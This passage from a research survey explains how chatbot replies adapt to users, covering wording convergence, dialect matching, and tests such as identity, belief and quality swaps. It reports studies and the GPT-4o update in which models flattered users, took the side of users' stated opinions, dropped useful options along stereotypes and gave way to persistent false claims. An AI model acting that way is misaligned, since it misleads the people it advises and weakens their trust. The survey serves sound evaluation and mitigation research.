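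This effect can be large, as in an invented collection of 100 exchanges about programming and 100 about cooking. In the programming exchanges, 90 messages and 90 replies contain the word "function", and 81 exchanges have it in both, as expected by chance. The cooking exchanges never use it. Convergence is 81/90 − 90/200 = 0.45 for the whole collection, about the same as ChatGPT's score for nouns, but 81/90 − 90/100 = 0 within the programming exchanges.

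Function words are less tied to topic, but topic still affects them. If a user asks why a program does not start, the answer will probably use negation too, because it has to describe what the program is not doing. Negation was the function-word class on which ChatGPT scored highest in English, at .213.

### Giving a model and a person the same message

An earlier experiment controls for topic by comparing a person's reply and a model's reply to the same message. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth had 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 take over one speaker's part from the sixth turn of everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. They compared each model's line with the original speaker's line at that point and with a random line from another conversation.

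For length and function words, they scored similarity as

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the values for the reply and the message before it. A 30-word reply to a 20-word message scores 0.80, and a 180-word reply scores 0.20.

In 38 of 48 comparisons (16 models on three collections), models reused significantly more of the previous message's words than people did. They matched its length more closely in 30 and repeated more proper names in only 17. Versions trained to follow instructions generally converged less than base models, except on proper names, which they repeated more than people did.

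This similarity score doesn't subtract the model's general habits, so it can show convergence where there is none. The largest Llama base model used few quantifiers (words like "some" and "many"), whether or not the previous message had one. Only 27% of those messages did, so leaving quantifiers out matched most of them and made the model appear to copy its partner. By contrast, the largest instruction-tuned Gemma used more conjunctions than the original speaker had in 47% of its lines, which probably lowered its score.

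The models were also playing a character in someone else's dialogue, and the researchers cut every line off at 40 tokens. The results on length therefore provide little evidence about a chatbot that answers a short question with a page of text.

### Comparing a reply with somebody else's message

Another way to remove general habits is to compare each reply with the message it answers and then with a message from a different conversation. Chen and colleagues did this for 1,319 long English conversations with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They measured how often each turn used ten classes of function words and computed the cosine similarity between turns.

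GPT-4o's replies were .068 more similar to their own user's message than to a stranger's. For users replying to GPT-4o, the difference was .037. The .068 matches Blevins's figure for English, but the two studies use different scales, so the match is a coincidence. The gap was much larger in GPT-4o's first reply, at .171, and was roughly level across the later ones. Testing only for growing similarity over a conversation would have missed this adaptation.

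The strangers' messages were usually about something else, so this design doesn't control for topic either. Most of the gap came from prepositions and articles, which Chen and colleagues regard as tied to topic. For users, the gap was .055 in conversations about coding but .018 in those that fit none of the topic categories.

Matching the two conversations by topic can change the conclusion. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game in which one describes an abstract shape and the other picks it out from a board of 20. As a baseline, they paired turns from different games that described the same shape at about the same stage. Human players shared more words with their real partner than with a player from another game, and the difference grew as the game went on. The GPT-5 agents shared nearly all their words with both.

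Every agent described the shapes in much the same way, so the apparent adaptation between them was sameness. Both players were GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a human partner who described the shapes differently.

### Rewriting one request in several varieties of English

The crossed test controls for topic most directly, because it keeps the content of the request fixed while changing the writing style. For *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 requests in Standard American English. They used fixed rules to produce versions in six other varieties, plus an informal and a formal version. In one request, "my sister, who keeps dragging me to the movies" became "who keep dragging me" in African American English.

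A reply that quotes the request would look adapted, so they ignored quotations and any run of four words that also appeared in the request. They then compared the difference between the replies with the difference between the requests:

convergence ratio = (rate in replies to the variety − rate in replies to Standard English) / (rate in the variety's requests − rate in Standard English requests)

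Suppose the British requests contain four British spellings per 100 words and the American ones contain none. If the replies contain 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, the ratio is (0.9 − 0.1)/(4 − 0) = 0.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differed as much as the requests did.

In October 2026, they sent 100 of the requests to five chatbots:

| | Informal English | British spelling | African American English | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
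|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | .053 | .187 | .006 | .024 | .116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .022 | .207 | −.003 | .020 | .148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .013 | .089 | .002 | .070 | .189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | .037 | .190 | .009 | .078 | .385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | .012 | .191 | .007 | .119 | .502 |

The chatbots answered mostly in Standard English. They partly followed British spelling and Nigerian Pidgin, but hardly adapted to informal writing or African American English. These figures are better evidence about style than the WildChat scores, because neither the topic nor copied phrases can explain them. They are still rough, because each chatbot answered each version only once, the dialect versions were generated by rules, and the scoring differed slightly between columns.

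Open models show where the default comes from. The OLMo-2-7B base model had a ratio of .171 for British spelling, which fell to .120 after supervised fine-tuning and .058 after preference training. But when told to reply in the user's variety, the model produced features of African American English at 57% of the rate in real text, compared with about 1% by default.

Uniform replies can also hide unequal training, which a tester would miss by looking only at the finished replies. Kou and colleagues took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English, and measured how preference training changed the probability of each. After they adjusted for how likely each reply was before training, they found that training favoured matching British and Australian spelling more than matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families. The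 reason may be social prestige, or spelling may be easier to match than grammar.

### Adapted wording with the same conclusion

One answer can show both convergence and sameness, because they can affect different features. Suppose a Londoner and a Texan each ask whether to quit their job and open a bakery. The model writes "flavour" to the Londoner and "flavor" to the Texan, so its spelling depends on the user. But both answers have the same tone, structure and conclusion, with a sympathetic opening, five headings and advice to save six months' expenses first.

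Even when a model edits a user's draft, it can shift the grammar toward a standard style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays with versions edited by three models. The edits cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, replacing personal accounts with impersonal, academic prose.

A model's positions can also stay fixed across users. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, turned 55 questions from the World Values Survey into requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, answered each request first without any context and then with "I'm writing to you from" followed by one of 12 countries. Another copy of Claude placed every answer on the survey's scale. A human coder checked 40 of the answers, and the coder's ratings were always within one point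 of Claude's.

Naming a country hardly changed Claude's positions. The average effect was 0.108 standard deviations, and no country's overall shift was statistically significant. That average may understate the changes because shifts in opposite directions cancel. A high number means a permissive view on some of the survey's scales and a strict one on others, so a consistent move towards stricter advice could average out to zero.

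The count of individual changes is more informative. The coded position changed in 138 of 545 combinations of question and country, or 25%, and 83 of those changes were towards the views of people in that country. Claude answered each combination only once, so we don't know how many positions would have changed if Pourdavood had sent the same text again. Chance could also explain some of the movement towards local views. When Claude answered the survey questions directly, its position was often more extreme than any country's average, and a random move away from an extreme would tend to bring it closer to every country's average.

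Pourdavood reports that Claude modestly adjusted its tone, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that its positions stayed fixed. The mix of firm recommendations and balanced discussion was about the same for every country and varied far more by subject. Claude gave firm recommendations in 80% of answers about gender and family and in 13% of answers on contested moral questions such as abortion.

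### Reporting each feature separately

A single style score would average the bakery answers' different spelling with their identical advice. It is more useful to run the crossed test on several features and report the user dependence of each:

| Feature | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Spelling, dialect words, choice between synonyms | Words copied from the request |
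| Length | Number of words | Longer requests may ask for more |
| Formality | Contractions, slang, readers' ratings | Automatic scores may not match readers' judgements |
| Structure | Headings, lists, order of points | Some tasks call for a list whoever asks |
| Stance | The recommendation and how firmly the answer states it | Chance changes between repeated answers |

Automatic measures of formality need to be checked against human judgement. Kou and colleagues had a panel compare 40 pairs of replies, and the panel judged 25 pairs equally formal. For the other 15, a score based on parts of speech matched the panel's choice of the more formal reply in only nine, little better than chance. A program trained on human judgements of formality matched it in 12.

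For vocabulary, the report should also give the rate in the user's own writing, because a reply can copy too much. When Kou and colleagues trained a small model on examples that only rewarded dialect, its Singlish replies used the trained features at 2.6 times the users' rate. It also began using dialect with people who wrote Standard English, at about one feature per 175 words. Convergence rose, so a tester who looked only at that measure would have counted the result as an improvement.

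Changes in stance need a separate test. If the recommendation changes when only the spelling or dialect does, the tester should check whether the new advice is worse. If the recommendation follows an opinion the user has stated, the model may be mirroring that opinion, which would be sycophancy rather than a change in style.

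## Separating sycophancy from useful adaptation

A crossed test can detect that advice changes with the user's opinion, but not whether the change makes the advice worse. Three swaps help to find out. Each changes one thing and keeps the rest of the input the same:

- An *identity swap* changes who the user is, such as from a poet to a banker.
- A *belief swap* changes what the user believes or hopes, such as from no opinion about a business plan to great excitement.
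- A *quality swap* changes the work or claim itself, for instance by leaving the rent out of the plan's budget.

Suppose four invented models mark business plans out of ten, and the tester records how much the average mark changes with each swap:

| Model | Banker instead of poet | Excited instead of neutral | Flawed plan instead of sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges fairly | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Defers to status | +2 | 0 | −5 |
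| Follows the user's hopes | 0 | +3 | −5 |
| Praises everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the quality swap can distinguish a fair model from one that praises everything. If a model gives every plan a nine, its sycophancy is the same across users, so the identity and belief swaps can't detect it.

The belief and quality swaps are more informative together. A model might score a sound plan eight whoever asks, but raise a flawed plan's score from three to seven when the user is excited. Excitement then adds only two points on average, but for excited users, who are the most likely to invest, the gap between the sound plan and the flawed one shrinks from five points to one.

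### Praise for everyone

Some models rarely find fault with any user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged that all ten narrators did. With no other information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 30% of its answers and GPT 4.1 Mini in 73%, with the other three models in between.

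These figures come from only half of a quality swap. A model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score, so a full test would also need versions of the stories in which the narrator behaved well.

The best-known case of a chatbot flattering its users followed an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

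The GPT‑4o update changed the model's default personality, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the result as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The tendency to please users was therefore widespread, but what the model said to please them depended on their mood.

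OpenAI attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw memory make the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval couldn't rule out flattery, because people often like being flattered. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. A quality swap might have caught the problem, since it doesn't measure whether users are pleased. OpenAI published no sycophancy rates for the update, so we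 can't tell how much of the flattery was the same for everyone.

### Kinds of sycophancy

Researchers divide sycophancy in several overlapping ways. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy about facts (informational), judgements (cognitive) and emotions (affective). Jain, Park and colleagues separate *agreement sycophancy*, which protects the user's self-image, from *perspective sycophancy*, which presents a subject from the user's point of view. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in chatbots, includes deference to users who claim expertise. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) adds a kind that involves false memories.

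| Kind | Example | Swap that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia | Belief: ask without suggesting an answer |
| Cognitive | Agreeing that one failed exam ruins a person's future | Quality: replace the claim with a reasonable one |
| Affective | Telling a furious user that anyone would be furious | Belief: describe the same events calmly |
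| Agreement | Finding no fault with someone who behaved badly | Quality: change the story so that they behaved well |
| Perspective | Disparaging a philosopher the user dislikes | Belief: reverse the preference |
| Deference to expertise | Repeating a doctor's mistaken opinion | Identity: remove the profession |
| False memory | Confirming a past conversation that never happened | Quality: ask about one that did |

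Flattery can be generic enough to suit any user ("That's a great idea") or personal ("That's a great idea, especially given your expertise in finance"). Du and colleagues propose that personal flattery does more harm because it makes people more confident in a bad decision, but they haven't tested this.

### What profiles and memory do to 13 models

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* introduces PRISK, a test that measures how personal information changes a model's answers. Each simulated user has a profile with ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference. Each also has a memory of invented past conversations, from which software retrieves the three most relevant to the question. The researchers tested 13 models with the profile and memory each switched on or off.

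A judge model scored the answers for sycophancy. A score of 100 means an answer is as balanced as one written for nobody in particular, and 0 means it leans heavily towards the user.

| Model | Neither | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 72.9 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 64.6 | 71.9 | 20.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 52.1 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 0.9 | 44.8 | 0.4 |
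| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.8 | 59.5 | 41.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8 | 40.1 | 87.4 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 46.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| Average of all 13 | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

On average, the profile lowered the score by 56 points, and memory lowered it by about 20. Together they lowered it by about 62, less than the sum, probably because a model that already sides with the user has little room to side with them more. Some models' low scores in the first column can't be due to the profile, because those scores were measured without it.

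Some answers openly cited the user's preference. When a simulated user who favoured pragmatism asked about the philosopher Hegel, GPT-5.4 wrote "From your stated preference, this is probably the main point" and then compared Hegel's writing to fog. Other answers were slanted only in their wording. Answering a professor who disliked Paul Feyerabend's ideas, Gemini 2.5 Pro called Feyerabend a "philosophical gadfly" without mentioning the professor's preference. A search for phrases like "given your background" would miss that answer, but a belief swap should catch it, because a professor who admired Feyerabend would get a warmer assessment.

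### The same habit with opposite verdicts

The researchers also took 1,000 questions that had led to sycophantic answers and tried each under 20 personalization conditions. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the conditions produced a sycophantic answer, while for only 5.5%, a quarter or fewer did. Sycophancy therefore seems to be a general tendency that depends little on the user, although the side the model takes does depend on the user's stated preference. When the researchers reversed that preference, 94.8% of the answers flipped to the opposite side.

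A sycophantic model's answers can be the same across users in one feature and differ in another. Suppose 20 people ask a model about Hegel, ten who love his work and ten who find it obscure. The model praises Hegel to the admirers and disparages him to the others. It sides with the user in all 20 answers, so user dependence for that feature is zero. Its verdict on Hegel depends entirely on the user's opinion of him, so user dependence for the verdict is 1 bit.

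The 57.8% figure probably overstates how often questions have this effect. Suppose half of all questions lead to sycophancy with 90% of personas and the other half with 10%. If researchers try each question once with a random persona and keep only the sycophantic cases, 90% of those cases will come from the first half. The 94.8% figure doesn't have this problem, but it applies only to opinion questions on which the profile states a preference.

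### Fewer useful options for each user

PRISK also measured whether personalization hides options that a user would want. The researchers combined 50 personas with 100 requests for advice, such as how to earn extra income. They pooled the answers to each request into a list of about 20 options, had a model mark which options were useful to each persona, and computed

useful-item recall = useful options in the answer / all options useful to that user

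Average recall was 81.3% without personal information, 55.0% with memory, 43.5% with a profile and 39.6% with both. The profile had the largest effect on GPT-5.4, whose recall fell from 87.4% to 34.2%.

A closer look at two of the requests suggests that stereotypes guided some omissions. When asked about extra income, the models steered young users towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts. They mentioned better-paid work such as consulting less to users in poor health. The comparison covered 42 options for each attribute, so an uncorrected 0.05 significance threshold would flag about two per attribute by chance. The general narrowing is therefore better established than any one of these patterns.

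Recall counts only options that were useful to that person, so the models were leaving out useful options, not just trimming irrelevant ones as a good adviser would. Raters hardly noticed, and their average usefulness rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 out of 5 when the model had both the profile and memory.

Pooling answers across users can hide this narrowing. If each user sees only four of ten options, but different users see different ones, all ten may still appear in the pooled answers.

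Memory can also make a model's answers to one person's different questions more alike. Hu and colleagues asked models varied questions related to a user's interests and scored how varied the answers were, with 100 meaning they had nothing in common. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.9 without memory and between 54.0 and 63.3 with memory, depending on which of four memory systems it used.

### Disagreements about the effect of context

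A profile could increase sycophancy because of the information in it or just because it adds text. *From Preference Data to Personalization* separates these explanations by giving models profiles that either match or don't match the person who supposedly wrote the message. Each of its 3,298 messages contains a claim tailored to a particular persona. The table compares the seven-point increase mentioned earlier with results from the study's other conditions, averaged over the same 14 models.

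| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 points |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| Long conversation with personal details, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Long series of science, maths and coding questions | −1.45 points |
| Matching profile, then the technical questions | +2.42 points |
| Matching profile, then the matching user's conversation | +3.53 points |

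A mismatched profile had almost no effect, so the added text alone can't explain the matching profile's effect. When 32,000 tokens of technical questions separated the matching profile from the message, it added 3.87 points (from −1.45 to +2.42), a little over half of what it added directly before the message. The effect also varied widely between models, from +0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to +21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

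A matching profile changes the user's identity and views together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. PRISK isolates the effect of views by reversing preferences, and its results suggest that the stated view is the main influence on answers to questions of opinion.

Jain, Park and colleagues collected real conversations from 38 American students, who used a study chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks and sent 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full conversation or a short memory profile extracted from it, followed by the ten Reddit stories. The last two columns show the change in the share of answers that found no fault with the narrator.

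| Model | No context | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Unrelated conversations also increased agreement, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. In the matched-profile study, by contrast, agreement fell slightly after technical questions. The two studies used different models and added different text, and science questions may set a more critical tone than general conversation. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because the researchers had to discard 38% of the students' conversations and 55% of the unrelated ones after the model responded with nonsense.

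The two studies also conflict on whether it matters what information the model has about the user. In the students' study, the accuracy of a model's picture of the user's personality had no significant effect on agreement. The test questions may explain the difference. Each message in the matched-profile study suited a particular persona, but the Reddit stories had nothing to do with the students, so details about the students gave the model little to use. That doesn't explain why the memory profiles had such large effects. Jain, Park and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalize the answer was responsible. A test with the instruction but no profile could check this.

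Perspective sycophancy did increase when the models inferred the user's politics more accurately. The students rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views, on a four-point scale. Context alone made no significant difference to these ratings. But for each additional point of accuracy, on a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

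### When adaptation is legitimate

To separate useful adaptation from sycophancy, it helps to ask whether the change would still make sense if the user's approval didn't matter, and whether the facts and the verdict stay the same.

| Change | Makes sense without approval? | Facts and verdict fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler words for a child | Yes | Yes |
| Kinder wording of a nervous student's low mark | Yes, it may help the student to learn | Yes |
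| Advice against quitting a job for someone with no savings | Yes, savings affect the risk | Facts yes, advice no |
| A higher mark for the nervous student | No | No |
| No mention of risk for an excited investor | No | No |

A verdict on an essay shouldn't depend on who wrote it, but advice about quitting a job can depend on the user's circumstances. Someone with a year's savings may need a different answer from someone with none, but two people with the same savings should hear the same assessment of the risk, even if one is hopeful and the other doubtful.

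A tester can make the user's approval matter less by moving the facts into the third person. "I have no savings and I'm excited about opening a bakery" becomes "Someone I don't know has no savings and is excited about opening a bakery." If the model warns about the stranger's plan but not the user's, its answer to the user was probably sycophantic. Earlier research cited by Jain, Park and colleagues found that models agree more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third. The tester should compare the verdicts rather than the tone, since people reasonably speak more gently to someone than about them.

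Empathy doesn't require agreement either. A chatbot can tell someone who failed an exam that their disappointment is understandable without agreeing that their future is ruined. The PRISK paper accepts that adapting to a user's emotions may be desirable in mental-health support, even though its test penalizes such adaptation in answers to factual questions.

Neither question catches a model that praises everyone, since such a model doesn't adapt at all. That still takes a quality swap.

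### Changing preference data and rewards

If raters prefer flattering answers, training on their choices will teach a model to flatter. In three collections of human preferences, *From Preference Data to Personalization* found a weaker preference for agreeable answers than this explanation suggests. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries.

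Part of the gap is harmless because it comes from cases where the user was right. But on moral questions where the user was wrong, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers recommend recruiting more representative raters and balancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreeing with users who should be corrected. They didn't train a model on such data, so we don't know how much this would help.

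The researchers tested changes to an automated reward by having a judge model score a small Llama model's answers, using written instructions about values such as supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one version with instructions to reward the value and one with instructions to reward its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the versions rewarded for the values, 36.9% in those rewarded for their opposites and 37.9% with neutral instructions.

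Even opposing these values therefore reduced sycophancy by only about one percentage point compared with neutral instructions. The researchers had also picked values that seemed likely to have an effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help if people come to regret following flattering advice, but satisfaction is still a form of approval. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode includes a measured result for the change.

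### Consistency training

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the user hints at one. The model first answers a neutral question. It then trains to give that answer, y, to versions of the question that contain a hint, such as "I like answer A". Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, write the quantity to minimize as

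loss = −Σ log p(y | x)

where the sum covers every version x with a hint. The loss falls as the neutral answer becomes more likely despite the hint. A variant matches the model's internal activations instead of its words.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions of consistency training, on words and on activations, using multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Gemma 3 27B avoided sycophancy 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after training on words and 80.1% after training on activations. Its accuracy on questions without a hint rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and improved less, to 89.2% and 86.7% respectively, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 and 2.5 points.

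The main weakness of consistency training is that it also makes models ignore users who are right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four versions of the method. In seven of the eight combinations of model and version, correct hints lost between 1.10 and 1.36 times as much influence as wrong ones. In the eighth, the ratio was 3.55 because wrong hints had barely lost any influence.

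Some of this loss is reasonable, because "I believe the answer is B" contains no evidence, and a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell a correct hunch from a wrong one. The result would be more worrying if it also held for users who explain why they are right, which this experiment didn't test. Using the correct answers to choose the training targets didn't solve the problem, and mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of hint.

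The position of the hint matters too. Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question. When they moved hints to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the wrong hints' influence. A user who pastes in a business plan and then adds "I'm so excited about this!" puts the hint at the end. Training with hints in several positions helped when the hint came at the end, but for one model it halved the benefit when the hint came first.

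Consistency training also can't correct flattery that the model gives everyone, because it trains the model to match the answer it gives when the user expresses no opinion. If the model calls every plan brilliant in that case, it learns to do the same when the user does express an opinion. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied the method to models that were already sycophantic and found that it made them more so.

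Rewarding correct answers directly may work better. Gupta and colleagues describe an experiment in which half the hints were right and the reward depended only on the final answer. The trained models kept their performance when the hint was correct. But this method requires questions with known answers, and a request for an opinion on a poem rarely has one.

### Limiting memory and adding a reflection step

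Removing personal information prevents a model from using it to flatter, but also from using it to help. OP-Bench measures the risk of giving models this information, with 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 simulated users. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and the memory system. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting users' false factual claims fell from 81.0 without memory to between 37.8 and 44.4 with it. Part of the problem was that memory systems retrieved past conversations even when they were irrelevant to the question.

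Hu and colleagues then tried five ways of filtering or condensing the retrieved memories before the model answered. With GPT-4o-mini, the stronger methods improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0% but lowered scores on a separate test of remembering users' details by up to 8.5%. Gentler methods preserved recall but improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. Every combination still scored well below the model without memory.

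Switching memory off completely has limited value if the model also flatters strangers. With no context about the user, GPT 4.1 Mini found no fault with the poster in 73% of its answers to the Reddit stories.

PRISK tested a *reflection step*, in which the model considers whether it needs the profile and memory before answering. The table compares scores with reflection, without it, and without any personal information, and gives the share of the lost points that reflection restored. "Irrelevant details" is a separate score for unnecessary mentions of the user's life.

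| Model | Irrelevant details | Sycophancy | Useful options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 35% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 81% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 93% | 42% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 38% | 29% |

Claude Haiku's 81% is less impressive than it looks because its sycophancy score was only 52.1 without personal information, and reflection brought it to 42.5.

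Reflection removed most of the irrelevant details for four of the five models, but restored few of the missing options for any of them. A model can stop mentioning that the user is a young woman and still recommend selling crafts. A company that adds a reflection step and checks only for explicit references to the profile will therefore overestimate how well the step worked.

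## Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

A remedy for one pattern can leave another untouched or make it worse, so a tester should finish the diagnosis before changing anything. Five tests, run in this order, are usually enough:

1. Score one response for repetition, and compare it with a good answer to the same task. If it loops, fix that before comparing users.
2. Resample the request for one user to see how much each feature varies by chance.
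3. Cross users. If a feature varies no more between users than it does for one user, compare it with a baseline to see whether people are getting too much of the same thing. If it varies more, the answers depend on the user.
4. Swap the user's stance, then the quality of the work. A verdict that follows the user's hopes is sycophantic, and so is one that stays favourable however bad the work is.
5. Trace the source. Remove the memory, the system prompt and the sampler's restrictions one at a time and, where possible, compare the model before and after each stage of training.

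The procedure continues after a positive result, because a model can have several faults at once. The swaps are worth running even if answers don't differ between users, since a model that praises every business plan would also show no difference between users.

| Pattern | Telling result | Fitting remedy | Tempting wrong remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition in one response | R is far above that of a good answer | Penalize repeated runs, or retrain at the point where loops begin | A prompt asking for originality |
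| Sameness across users | One idea dominates for every user, well above the baseline | Draw from a list of candidates, or train on many people's answers | A repetition penalty |
| Sycophancy towards each user | The verdict follows the user's hopes | Judge the work without the user's hopes in view | A higher temperature |
| Praise for everyone | The verdict ignores quality, whoever asks | Reward correct verdicts on both sound and flawed work | Hiding user context |
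| Useful tailoring | Wording or advice follows the user's needs, and the facts stay fixed | None | Giving everyone the same answer |

### A repetition penalty sees one text

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives formulas in which a repetition penalty changes a token's score only if the model has already generated that token in the current response. Every new session starts with no generated tokens, so if a thousand users ask for a metaphor about time, the first "river" in each answer carries no penalty. The penalty therefore can't switch some of those answers to a different metaphor, such as a thief.

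Penalizing stock phrases also did little to make answers more varied in an experiment by Khan and Wester (2026). *Seeing the Hivemind* describes their writing tool, which lowers the scores of words in stock phrases. It finds many of these phrases by sampling the model 12 times and looking for ones that recur, so it uses information about other answers, unlike an ordinary repetition penalty. In a test with 1,200 answers, this penalty removed an average of 0.38 stock phrases per answer but raised the average embedding distance between answers by only 0.002. Another component of the tool, which subtracts a smaller model's scores from the main model's, raised the distance by 0.149, but used alone it made the text incoherent.

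The tool's fluency controls, which include an ordinary repetition penalty, lowered the distance between answers by 0.028. They also block repeated runs and exclude unlikely tokens, so the penalty's share of that effect is unknown.

A repetition penalty can also make narrowing harder to notice. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) followed a small Qwen model through nine rounds of training on its own output. With the model's default penalty of 1.1, its vocabulary shrank, but it used the remaining words more evenly. Without the penalty, vocabulary size and evenness both fell. A tester who measured only evenness would have concluded that the model with the penalty was becoming more varied.

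Even within one response, penalizing repeated words may not stop a model from repeating ideas. In an example from *TokenSwift* (2025), a method for generating very long texts, repetition began after about 5,000 tokens without a penalty. With one, it began after about 60,000 tokens, and the model repeated ideas rather than exact words.

### A higher temperature keeps the slant

Temperature makes each answer less predictable, but it doesn't remove the user's influence on which answer is likely. For a one-word verdict, the effect is easy to calculate:

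odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Suppose a model calls a flawed business plan sound 50% of the time for a neutral user and 95% of the time for an excited one. Those are odds of 1 to 1 and 19 to 1. A temperature of 2 changes them to 1 to 1 and 4.4 to 1, or 50% and 81%, which narrows the gap from 45 points to 31. Reducing it to 5 points would take a temperature of about 15, far above the level at which ordinary text becomes incoherent.

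Extra randomness also seems a poor remedy for models giving in during long conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who argued for a false belief over as many as 25 turns. On factual questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to state or keep to the correct position in 50% of conversations within 5 turns and in 92% within 25. In at least half of the analysed replies where a model gave in, its written reasoning still contained the correct position. Those models already had the right answer, so a higher temperature would not have supplied what was missing.

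Changing the temperature also doesn't remove the influence of context other than the user's opinion. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested how Llama-3.3-70B compared countries in five deployment contexts, including a vlog. Of 60 comparisons between contexts, 22 showed a significant difference at a temperature of 1, and 25 to 31 did at lower temperatures. The extra randomness hid a few of the differences, but most remained.

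Temperature is often a poor remedy for sameness too. Skobelev and colleagues prove that changing it only redistributes probability among answers the model could already give, so it can produce the right amount of variety and still favour the wrong answers. Jain and colleagues counted how many of GPT-4o's answers differed in a way users would care about. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 added less than half an answer on average in each of eight types of task. Generating new answers with the earlier ones in context raised the count for one type from 1.50 to 4.94.

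The effect of raising the temperature also depends on how developers trained the model. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested several versions of Olmo and found an appreciable effect only in the one whose training stopped after supervised fine-tuning. The similarity score among that version's own stories fell from 99.2 at a temperature of 0.2 to 76.9 at 1. At very high temperatures, the extra variety may be useless. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a study of models in conversation with each other, reports that text at a temperature of 2 was fragmented, with more varied words but no lasting differences in meaning.

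### Personalization can narrow each person's choices

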